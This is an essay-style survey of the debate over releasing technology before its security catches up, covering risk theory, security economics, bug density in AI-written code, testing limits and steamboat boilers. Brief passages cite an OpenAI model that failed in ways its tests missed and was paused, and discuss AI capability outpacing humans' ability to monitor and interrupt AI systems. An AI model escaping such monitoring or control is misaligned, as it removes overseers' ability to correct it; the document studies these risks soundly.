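# Building technology at full speed when security lags behind

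## The argument for building at full speed and the objection to it

Building at full speed means developing, releasing or spreading a technology without waiting for its security to catch up. Engineers have done it with steam engines, operating systems and artificial intelligence (AI). Defenders argue that mistakes are a normal part of progress and should be fixed as they come to light. Critics answer that even an expected mistake can do great harm once millions of people depend on the same system. The security lag is the time between when a new capability comes into use and when it is adequately protected. The two sides disagree about how long a lag people should accept, and for which technologies.

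### The basic terms

Suppose an electronic front-door lock opens when a resident, or a guest with a temporary code, holds a phone against it. The programmers forgot to make the lock check the date on guest codes, so a code from last summer still works. This is a bug, a mistake in a system's design or code that makes it behave in an unintended way. Many bugs are only a nuisance, such as one that makes the lock show the wrong battery level, but this one is also a vulnerability because an attacker can use it to do harm. A burglar who works out how to collect old codes from holiday-rental messages and try them on doors has an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. The maker can then release a patch, a change to the software that makes it check the date, but old codes will keep opening each lock until the patch is installed on it.

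Safety is protection from accidental harm, and security is protection from deliberate attack. A lock needs both, but they can conflict. A lock that opens when the power fails lets residents escape a fire, but it also lets in a burglar who cuts the power. The number of locks also matters. A locksmith who fits one door badly endangers one household, but if a company has sold two million electronic locks without a date check, all of them have the same flaw. This is a shared fault, meaning one that is present in many copies of a system, so that all of them can fail together.

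### The argument for full speed

The argument mostly concerns release. It defends putting a technology into people's hands before its makers can vouch for its security. In steps, it runs:

1. Nobody can foresee every fault in a new technology.
2. Use reveals the faults that foresight missed.
3. Delay withholds benefits from the people who would have had them.
4. Rivals will not wait, so one maker's restraint protects few people.
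5. Therefore makers should build and release now, and repair later.

The steps come from different writers, and none of them should have to answer for all five.

The argument and the objection to it draw most on the work of Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley. Wildavsky (1988), in *Searching for Safety*, compared two ways of managing risk, "trial and error, and trial without error", in an opening line that Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes. Under trial without error, nobody may try something until somebody has shown that it will do no harm. This requires anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage. Wildavsky thought a society usually does better with resilience, by which he meant learning from error how to bounce back in better shape. Anticipation works only if the authority correctly guesses which of many possible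 dangers will occur, while resilience does not depend on that guess. His introduction gives the example of jogging, which raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over the runner's life, so a runner cannot get the long-term benefit without taking the short-term risk.

Programmers reached a similar view in a different way. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) based his argument on Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds and a loosely organized group of volunteers were writing over the internet. Raymond had believed that the most important software needed a small group working in isolation and releasing no test version before it was ready. Torvalds did the reverse, in a style Raymond sums up as "release early and often, delegate everything you can". It worked, and Raymond's explanation, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", became a slogan.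 He meant that if enough people use a program and read its code, each fault will be obvious to someone.

Raymond acknowledged that early releases are "almost by definition buggy versions", in a passage quoted on Glasp, a site for collecting quotations, and he had feared that they would wear out users' patience. Torvalds avoided this by treating his users as co-developers. Someone who runs an unfinished operating system at home, reads its code and sends in a fix has chosen the risk and can do something about it. A tenant behind the faulty lock has not chosen the risk, cannot fix it and very likely cannot read the code, so the Linux experience is weaker evidence for consumer products than the slogan suggests.

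Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, argues that delay kills people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. His list of enemies includes the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that society should hold a technology back while serious doubts about its safety remain. He blames it for blocking civilian nuclear power, "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of the value it produces. On that figure, a delay that costs the maker one dollar costs everyone else 49. The estimate is useful, but it covers only benefits. Andreessen does not estimate how many people would die because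 of a particular delay, or weigh those deaths against the deaths a faulty release might cause.

He also applies the step about rivals to nations, writing that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic competitors. Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things* reported that US President Donald Trump has used the same reasoning against new AI rules, which he thinks would hamper American companies against Chinese ones. Unlike the rest of the argument, this step depends on what competitors are doing, so it would fail if a law or an agreement held all of them back at once.

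OpenAI has defended a gentler version of this argument. It once withheld a language model, GPT-2, because it feared malicious use. It later adopted what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a series of steadily more capable systems, and gave three reasons in a statement that thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company learns about safety and misuse from the current system before it builds the next one, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits sooner. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* correctly observed that this approach also suits the company's commercial strategy, though that does not make the reasons bad.

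OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides some direct evidence for learning from use. The company found that a model built for long tasks failed in ways its tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". But the model was in limited internal use, under monitoring, and the company could withdraw it from every user. The episode therefore supports small, closely monitored trials much more strongly than it supports releasing technology to the public and fixing it afterwards.

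The company's latest statement moves further from the five steps. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), co-written by Altman and published on 30 November, still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. It also calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the proposal would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, under shared standards that keep cautious laboratories from losing ground to the rest. OpenAI accepts that rivals will not wait under present rules, and treats this as a reason to change the rules. Also on 30 November, the head of the rival company Anthropic called for a "speed limit" on AI development, according to Landymore's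 *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

### The objection

Critics of building at full speed accept most of what its defenders say about foresight and use, but deny that people can always learn from their mistakes. They argue that trial and error works when errors are small, visible, and reversible, and when the harm falls on those who chose to take the risk.

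The philosopher Robert Goodin stated the core of this objection in "No Moral Nukes", a 1980 article against nuclear power. He argued that learning by doing suits a technology only if people have good reason to expect small errors and can recognise and correct them promptly. Nuclear power failed both tests in his view, because the same physics allows both minor and catastrophic accidents, and the harm from leaking radiation may surface too late for anyone to change course.

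Resources' *The Faustian Bargain*, an essay from the same debate, is mainly concerned with reversibility. The title phrase comes from Alvin Weinberg, who described a bargain between society and its atomic scientists and engineers. A few decades of nuclear fission would leave a dangerous material that somebody must monitor and manage essentially forever, so stopping later would not end the burden. The essay treats the choice as an ethical one that cost-benefit analysis cannot settle and may obscure. Most of the people who would do the monitoring are not yet born and had no say in the bargain.

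In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways nobody planned. In a tightly coupled one, each failure sets off the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Hidden Cove takes this thesis as the problem Wildavsky had to answer. The full-speed argument starts from a weaker form of the same premise, but Perrow drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He wanted society to give up technologies whose inevitable accidents could be catastrophic, and he thought nuclear power was one of them.

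In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) extended the objection to the most extreme risks. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal one kills them or cripples them for good. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. Bostrom wrote that with such risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", and he called it unworkable to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience.

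Bostrom's objection to trial and error concerns existential risks, so by itself it applies to few cases. He counted Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical disaster, AIDS and both world wars among the hazards that humankind has survived, and said that such hazards have shaped our habits by trial and error. Stolen customer records are far less serious than any of these. But he also pointed out that a disaster the world can endure may be terminal for the people it strikes, and this applies to everyday technology too. If a software fault stops a hospital's equipment and a patient dies, engineers can learn from the error and repair the fault for later patients, but not for the one who died.

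Deliberate attacks make it especially hard to meet the requirement that people can see the error. Everyone nearby hears a boiler burst, but an intruder who copies a company's files has every reason to leave the originals in place, so the company may not discover the theft, or learn from it, for months. A patch can then fix the code, but it can't recover the stolen copies.

Wildavsky replied that caution also harms people, and he wanted every safety rule to prevent more deaths than it causes. If a government bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may turn to a much less well understood substitute. Contemporary Thinkers, a reference site on political thinkers, reports this example and his broader complaint that rules prescribing the "safest" known practice block the experiments that would have found a safer one. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by CEI,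 an advocacy think tank sympathetic to him, gives his maxim "wealthier is healthier": richer people buy better food, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often, so an expensive rule can cause deaths by making people poorer.

In a letter dated 1 April 1979, days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979, *Trial Without Error*) denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He wrote that mistakes and accidents show that risk is part of life. The point about the victims of delay is a good one, and critics of full speed too often skip it. Nobody can name the patient whom an unreleased drug would have saved, so that patient's death is easy to leave out of the count, even though it is just as final as a death from a faulty product.

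The reply is strongest when delay and release each put a limited number of people at risk, because someone can then try to compare the two. It is weak when a single error might leave nobody able to recover, as Wildavsky knew. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) supposed a world so precarious, or so short of trust in its institutions, that "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe". People in that world, they wrote, would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Ten years later Wildavsky still agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He and his critics therefore disagree less about the principle than about how many technologies can produce such an error and whether the maker or the doubter bears the burden of proof.

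### From unavoidable bugs to acceptable speed

People in this debate often conflate three claims: that security usually lags, that nobody can avoid bugs, and that full speed is therefore acceptable. The first is about timing, and it could be true whether the lag is a week or thirty years. The second is about the limits of engineering. Someone can accept both without knowing how much damage the bugs will do, which is what anyone deciding whether to release needs to know.

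Suppose two companies each release a program with a hundred undiscovered bugs, and each will take six months to fix them. One program keeps shopping lists and the other runs two million door locks. Most people would let the first company go ahead but want to ask the second some questions. Since the bugs and the lag are the same, something else must explain why people respond differently.

The argument is missing a premise about harm, roughly that the damage faults do before anyone repairs them is smaller than the benefit of not waiting, that people can recover from it, and that it does not fall mainly on those who had no say. Anyone who can defend that premise for a particular technology has a real argument for releasing it at full speed. Without it, the certainty of bugs can just as well support caution. A maker who knows that faults remain has reason to keep the old version ready and to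 try a staged release, in which a small share of users gets a change first and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong.

In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stated a version of the premise to Politico's newsletter Decoded. "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, he said, in remarks that Republic World quoted. These bad things included major hacks, scams and misuse, but he expected people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad. But *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he rejected catastrophic risks and loss of control in the same interview. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that he told Fortune a 10 per cent chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade was unacceptable, and that developers should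 be willing to slow down when safety falls behind.

Altman's argument is better than simply saying that bugs are inevitable, because he names the harms he would accept and those he would not. But it is still a forecast, and he heads a company that sells the technology. His argument also compares total good with total harm. The good may well be greater even if a few rare failures cause most of the harm and the people they hurt are not the people who benefited.

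### Why security lags when engineers know better

Engineers have known for decades that fixing holes one at a time is a poor way to make a system secure. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that they keep doing it for economic reasons, and that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weakness does.

Anderson began with cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud although they spent less on security. Four countries are a small sample, and they differ in more than the burden of proof, but the pattern fits Anderson's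 general rule that trouble is likely wherever one party can protect a system and another suffers when protection fails.

Software markets add a reward for being first. An operating system is worth more to each user the more other people use it, partly because developers write programs for the popular system. The first copy may cost millions to produce, while later copies cost almost nothing. Users who switch systems have to buy new programs and learn how the new system works. Together these features tend to leave one company with most of the market, so a company that spends an extra year on security may lose the market to a competitor. Anderson summed up the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and thought it "perfectly rational behaviour in many markets", though cynics attributed it to Bill Gates's character.

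Security can even make a young product less attractive. A company with a new platform has to attract outside developers, and strict security rules make their work harder. Anderson gave this as the reason Microsoft sold Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security support. Windows NT had controls on what each program could access, but most applications ran with an administrator's powers, so the controls often made no difference.

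Many of the losses fall on strangers. When Anderson was writing, attackers were taking over home computers and using them together to flood websites with traffic. He wrote that a computer's owner might happily pay $100 to protect it from attack, but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The economist Hal Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks where the floods began, who could then press their customers to install protection.

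Buyers might correct some of this by paying more for secure products, if they could recognise them. Anderson used the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market to show what happens when they cannot. In the example, 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are on sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect even odds will offer $2,000. At that price no owner of a good car will sell, buyers notice they are getting only bad ones, and the price drops to $1,000. Anderson and his colleague Tyler Moore later applied the point to software in a paper quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). They argued that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing extra for strengthening their code.

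Independent testing should help, but how much it helps depends partly on who pays the tester. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the vendor pays and so has a motive to seek out the least demanding evaluator. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme satisfactory in none of them. Failures are to be expected in disputed cases, so his experience shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

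Attackers have an advantage because they need only one vulnerability, while the defender has to find them all. Anderson illustrated this with an invented product that has a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. Anderson wrote that a defender with 10 million hours finds 100,000 bugs and still has only a 10 per cent chance of having found the attacker's. His assumptions in fact give 10,000 bugs and a 1 per cent chance, which makes the defender's position worse. He suggested partial solutions, such as a single repair that removes a whole class of bugs, or a security-critical core small enough for people to check completely. He doubted that vendors would adopt a small core soon, because it would make applications harder to write.

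Researchers quickly took up this line of work, holding a first workshop on the economics of information security in June 2002. By the time of Anderson's later retrospective, *Security Economics*, the work had begun to affect public policy. It is most relevant to the promise to make repairs later. A company gains from being first, so it has a reason to release early. Once customers find it expensive to leave, the company has less reason to hurry the repairs, unless something else, such as legal liability, makes it pay for the damage. Since it collects the early gains and passes on many of the losses, it is likely to judge the harm more leniently than its customers would.

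## How many bugs to expect and how much harm they can do

Whether it is acceptable to build at full speed depends largely on how much damage a product's faults do before anyone fixes them. Nobody can know that in advance, but a few simple calculations narrow the range, and both sides of the debate rely on them.

### Bugs per thousand lines

Engineers estimate how many bugs a program contains by multiplying its size by a density, usually given in bugs per thousand lines of code. In the programming handbook *Code Complete*, Steve McConnell (2004) put the industry average at about 1 to 25 bugs per thousand lines of delivered software. At that density, a million-line program would ship with about 1,000 to 25,000 bugs.

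Safety-critical software can have far fewer bugs. In *They Write the Right Stuff*, the journalist Charles Fishman (1996) reported that the last three versions of the Space Shuttle's flight software, each about 420,000 lines long, had one error each, or two to three per million lines. The Shuttle team worked slowly and spent about $35 million a year, which few makers of consumer software would pay for a program of that size.

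Both figures are old and count only the errors that somebody found, so a team that searches harder will report a higher density for the same code. Still, the top of McConnell's range is about ten thousand times the Shuttle's figure. Bugs may be unavoidable, but their number depends heavily on how much time and money the maker spends.

### Does AI-written code have more bugs?

Programmers now have AI systems write much of their code. This could change the density of bugs, or it could just produce more code at the same density.

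*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) tested the density directly. The researchers took 787,562 functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) that people had written for open-source projects. They then had AI models from three families write each function afresh from its written description. A static analyser, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, checked every version for security weaknesses. The table shows the share of functions with at least one finding.

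| Language | Human | OpenAI GPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The AI functions were only about half as long as the human ones, probably because they left out error handling and unusual cases. The difference per line is therefore larger than the table shows. In Python, the OpenAI model's code had about three times as many findings per line as human code. But in C, the human code had the most high-severity findings, 13,565 against 5,941 to 11,491 for the models. Most of these were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

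Most of the models in this experiment were old by 2026. The researchers also tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the tasks, and its code for about a third of them had security findings. They had chosen those tasks because earlier code for them was full of problems, so a third is not the model's normal rate.

In real projects, the difference between AI and human code mostly disappears. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified AI code in public repositories through comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and compared it with older human code of similar length from the same projects. The AI code triggered 10.04 alerts per thousand lines and the human code 13.56. Many of these alerts concerned unused code, which is seldom dangerous. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514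 per thousand lines for AI code and 0.52 for human code.

The two studies' results differ even for individual languages. Mao and colleagues found more high-risk alerts in AI code than in human code in C, and fewer in Python and Java, the reverse of what the experiment found. One explanation they suggest is that developers review and rework AI code before keeping it. Developers who openly credit an AI tool in a comment may also be more careful than average.

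*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2021, 2024 and 2026 versions of 50 long-lived Java and Python projects. By 2026, all of them showed traces of AI agents at work. The study found no statistically significant change in the density of bugs or vulnerabilities, but with so few projects and so few vulnerabilities in each, it could easily have missed a modest change.

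*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used a stronger design, comparing projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects that did not over the same months. In 401 projects where an agent was the first AI tool, the number of lines added each month rose by 77 per cent and static-analysis warnings rose by 18 per cent. The researchers adjusted for project size, so more code alone should not explain the extra warnings. In 117 projects that already used AI editors, the number of lines added barely changed and warnings rose by an estimated 19 per cent, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. Some adopters already differed from the projects they were compared with before the agents arrived, which weakens the case that the agents caused the increase. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that an earlier study of the AI code editor Cursor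 found a temporary gain in speed and a lasting 30 per cent rise in warnings.

Some widely quoted figures do not show whether AI-written code has more flaws per line than human code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding that 45 per cent of AI code samples failed security tests, while *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that 87.9 per cent of AI-attributed files on the code-hosting site GitHub had no detectable weakness. Neither figure includes a comparison with human code. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the company CodeRabbit made such a comparison for 470 proposed code changes and found 1.7 times as many issues per change when an AI had co-written it. The ratio per line would be the same only if the AI and human changes were equally long.

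Together, the studies do not establish whether AI has raised or lowered the density of serious vulnerabilities in finished software. But the volume of code can still be a problem. Suppose a team writes 77 per cent more code each month, all of it with AI, and at the lower alert density that Mao and colleagues measured. The new code will still trigger about 31 per cent more alerts each month (1.77 × 0.74 = 1.31). High-risk alerts will rise by about 75 per cent, since their density hardly differs. Alert density would have to fall by about 43 per cent to keep the total from rising.

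Human review may not keep up with that volume. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 15 professional engineers who completed security-relevant tasks with an AI assistant. None put a security requirement in the first prompt, even when they had just discussed the relevant weakness in an interview. The researchers concluded that engineers now think about security mainly when they review code, and less when they write it. If so, bug density in released software depends more than before on careful review, but a team that produces more code has less time to review each line.

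### What testing can show

Even a perfect test record proves less than people tend to think. This weakens the argument, which a maker might make, that the number of bugs is unimportant if tests show that the product almost never fails.

Let p be the chance that a single use fails. If the uses are independent, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean record very unlikely, so testers can rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out solves

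(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large n gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the product a billion times a day, the tests are compatible with up to 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the maker would need three billion trials without a failure.

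This calculation partly supports releasing early, since real use can provide far more trials than any laboratory. If a maker gives a new version to 1 per cent of users and they use it ten million times on the first day without a failure, the upper bound for a full release drops from 300,000 failures a day to 300. The other 99 per cent of users have taken no risk from the new version. The calculation therefore supports a staged release much more strongly than a release to everyone at once.

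The formula also assumes that the trials resemble later use, but attackers deliberately use the software in ways the trials did not. Ordinary users might never trigger a bug that only one random input in a trillion sets off, but an attacker who works out that input can send it every second. Trials without failures are therefore some evidence of safety from accidents but very weak evidence of security.

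Aircraft software must meet a much stricter standard. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no feasible amount of testing can establish the failure rates that life-critical systems require. A common target is one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 34 years on ten thousand computers running day and night. Butler and Finelli also found that models that predict future reliability from how failures become rarer as testers fix bugs still require too much testing.

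Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) came to much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In one calculation, the only evidence of a system's reliability is its record of running without failure. If every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, the chance that a system will run for another s hours without failure, after t hours without one, is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failure therefore has only an even chance of getting through another year.

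Engineers can also use other evidence, such as a careful design process. In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, Schneidewind (1997) argued that statistical predictions can increase trust in the Space Shuttle's software. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli, because a prediction can justify more trust without establishing a failure rate of one in a billion hours. For life-critical systems, a NASA page under Butler's name recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to specify a program's behaviour and prove that the program meets the specification. Such a proof can cover inputs that no tester would think to try, but it cannot show that the specification was right.

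Engineers have also hoped to reach very low failure rates by combining several ordinary programs. Suppose three teams each write their own version of a flight-control program, each version fails on one flight in a thousand, and the aircraft is lost only if all three fail together. If the failures are independent, this happens on one flight in a billion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm independence at such low rates by experiment. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had already tested the assumption at higher rates by running a million tests on 27 versions of one program, written separately from the same specification. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, which showed that programmers working separately can still make the same mistakes.

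### Why an average hides the danger

Two products can have the same expected number of failures but very different risks. Suppose a million machines each have a 0.001 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the expected number of failures is 1,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year departs from the average, is

√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32.

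Almost every year will have between 900 and 1,100 failures, and the chance of 1,200 or more is less than one in a billion. The maker can hire repair crews and stock spare parts to match.

Now suppose the machines are perfectly reliable except for one shared fault, which has a 0.001 chance of stopping all of them in a given year. The expected number of failures is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is

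1,000,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 31,600.

A shared fault causes no failures in a typical year, but about once in a thousand years it makes everything fail, and no repair service could cope with that. A fault of this kind occurred in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped millions of Windows computers.

A maker gets little warning of such a fault from experience. The machines have a 99 per cent chance of running for ten years without a failure, and a maker with that record might well call them safer than the independent machines, which fail about 1,000 times a year. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3,000 years without a total stoppage to show that the annual chance of one is below 0.001.

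Most real systems fall between the two cases, and even a weak connection between failures makes a large difference. If each pair of machines has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always fail together, the standard deviation for N machines is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]).

With a million machines and a correlation of 0.001, it rises from 32 to 1,000. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in a test of a few dozen machines.

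Critics who accept all of this still need one more premise, that a thousand failures at once are worse than a thousand spread over time, which is often true. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can go to the next hospital, unless the same fault has stopped that one too. If the damage grows with the square of the number of machines down at once, the shared fault causes about 1,000 times as much expected damage as the independent failures, even though the average number of failures is the same. The square is only an illustration, and where each failure does separate harm, as with a million broken battery displays, the average may be enough to estimate the damage.

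AI systems are especially likely to share faults because companies build many products on the same few models. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that deployments sharing a model, data or infrastructure may also share vulnerabilities, but that the consequences depend on each deployment's safeguards. A company that limits what its copy of the model may do can suffer much less from the same weakness than one that does not.

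### How large the worst losses can be

So far, the largest possible loss has been known, because there were only a million machines. For data breaches, researchers have to use past incidents to estimate how bad the worst cases get, and they disagree about how to do it.

In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2010), Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found that, above a certain size, the chance of a breach exposing the personal data of more than v people is proportional to v to the power −0.7. A breach ten times as large is therefore only about five times as rare. Breaches affecting ten million people would together affect about twice as many people as breaches affecting one million, even though there are fewer of them. A distribution that falls this slowly has no finite average, so the average of past breaches keeps rising as larger ones arrive and cannot be used to predict future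 losses.

Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest (2016) disputed this in *Hype and Heavy Tails*. They analysed a decade of American breaches and found that the sizes followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Such a distribution has a finite average. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the decade. Heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, occasionally produce enormous breaches even when the underlying risk is unchanged, and a few of these had made the problem appear to be growing.

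The two distributions can look alike at common breach sizes. They differ most for the largest breaches, which are too few to show easily which distribution fits better. Both are only approximations at the extreme, because no breach can expose more people than exist. The number of exposed records is also only a rough guide to harm, since a leak of ten million email addresses may do less damage than a leak of ten thousand medical files.

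The choice of distribution matters to insurers and to anyone forecasting a trend, but the advice to a maker deciding whether to release a product is similar under either distribution. If losses follow a log-normal distribution and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 3, for instance, the average loss is about 90 times the median. A company could then see dozens of breaches, nearly all of them cheap, and badly underestimate the average loss. Altman's forecast that AI will do far more good than bad could be wrong for the same reason.

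### Whether repairs use up the bugs

People who argue for building at full speed promise to fix bugs later. If a program has a limited number of bugs, each fix leaves fewer for attackers to find, and the program gradually becomes safer. The promise is much less useful if there are so many bugs that fixes hardly reduce the number.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla looked for signs that repairs were substantially reducing the number of vulnerabilities left in a program. He reasoned that if they were, people should find new ones more slowly as the program aged. His data did not show a clear slowdown, and he could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years. He therefore doubted that finding and publishing vulnerabilities was worth the effort. Publication tells attackers about a flaw that many users will be slow to patch, and the repair gives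 little protection if many other flaws remain.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) found more encouraging evidence in *Milk or Wine*, a study of whether software becomes more secure with age. They traced the vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority. Of these, 62 per cent were already in the code when the period began. The rate at which people reported these old vulnerabilities fell significantly over time, as it should if fewer remained. But the decline was slow, and half of the old vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

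The two results are compatible, because Rescorla showed only that his data could not reveal a shrinking stock of bugs, and OpenBSD is an unusually favourable case. Ozment and Schechter's result for old code is the better evidence that repair can work, though it covers only one system.

Their result also doesn't mean that the whole program becomes safer, because developers keep adding new code. Suppose they add 100 vulnerabilities a year, and each has the same chance of discovery every year, with a median life of 2.6 years. The average life is then about 3.75 years, and the number of vulnerabilities in the program settles at about 375 (100 × 3.75). If developers add code 77 per cent faster, with the same density of vulnerabilities, the number climbs towards about 660. It falls only if they remove vulnerabilities faster than they add them. Finding more isn't enough by itself, and in 2026 AI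 tools found flaws faster than people could repair them.

### A slow response and a widening gap

Critics of full speed often say that security is falling further and further behind. This is a stronger claim than saying that it is behind, and Sienicki and Sienicki express the difference in two inequalities about AI. The first concerns a slow response:

time between important changes < time needed for an adequate response

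The second describes a widening gap:

growth rate of capability > growth rate of control

Sienicki and Sienicki use "control" to mean the combined ability of developers, institutions and governments to evaluate, monitor, limit and interrupt what AI systems do. They stress that the first inequality does not imply the second. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, or the developer may hold it back until the response is ready.

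For example, a company might change its product every month but need three months to secure each change. If its security staff work on several changes at once, they stay about three changes behind. The first inequality holds, but the gap stays the same as long as the changes are of similar size. If each change is larger than the last, the same three-month delay leaves a growing amount unprotected. Suppose capability doubles every year and protection always matches the capability of three months earlier. Protection then stays at 84 per cent of capability, so the gap is constant as a percentage, but its absolute size doubles every year.

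A product with generous safeguards can lose some of its margin without harm as the gap widens. A product that was unsafe at release stays unsafe if the gap remains constant. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that there is no agreed scale for measuring capability and control together, so they do not claim that either inequality describes AI today.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are more confident, writing in *AI Security Priorities* that the gap between AI adoption and security readiness "continues to widen". They drew on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, which can show what those experts believe but cannot measure the gap. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. Researchers could test the claim by following a fixed set of systems for several years and counting how many serious flaws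 are found and how many remain unrepaired. A rising number of unrepaired flaws would support the claim, provided that the search was equally thorough each year.

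## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1816 to 1852

American steamboats are the oldest well-documented case of a useful technology developing faster than its safety engineering. Their boilers began to explode in 1816, but Congress passed no effective safety law until 1852. In the main history, "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), John G. Burke argues that repeated disasters forced the country to give up the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi dispute part of this account in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux" (1994), where they found that steamboat travel had been becoming safer per mile long before Congress acted.

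### Why owners wanted high pressure

James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Watt knew that higher pressure would give more power, but he opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. His patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon designed high-pressure engines.

Steamboat builders on the Mississippi and its tributaries had strong reasons to use high-pressure engines. The *New Orleans*, an enlarged version of a Hudson River boat, entered service on the Mississippi in 1812. It performed poorly in the shallow, turbulent water and ran aground for good in 1814, according to *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022). Western boats needed an engine light enough for shallow water and powerful enough to move against the current. The high-pressure engine was both, and it was cheap to build and easy to repair. It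 burned a lot of fuel, but fuel was plentiful, while money and skilled workers were scarce. Traffic on the western rivers grew from about 31 million passenger-miles in 1825 to 1.4 billion in 1852.

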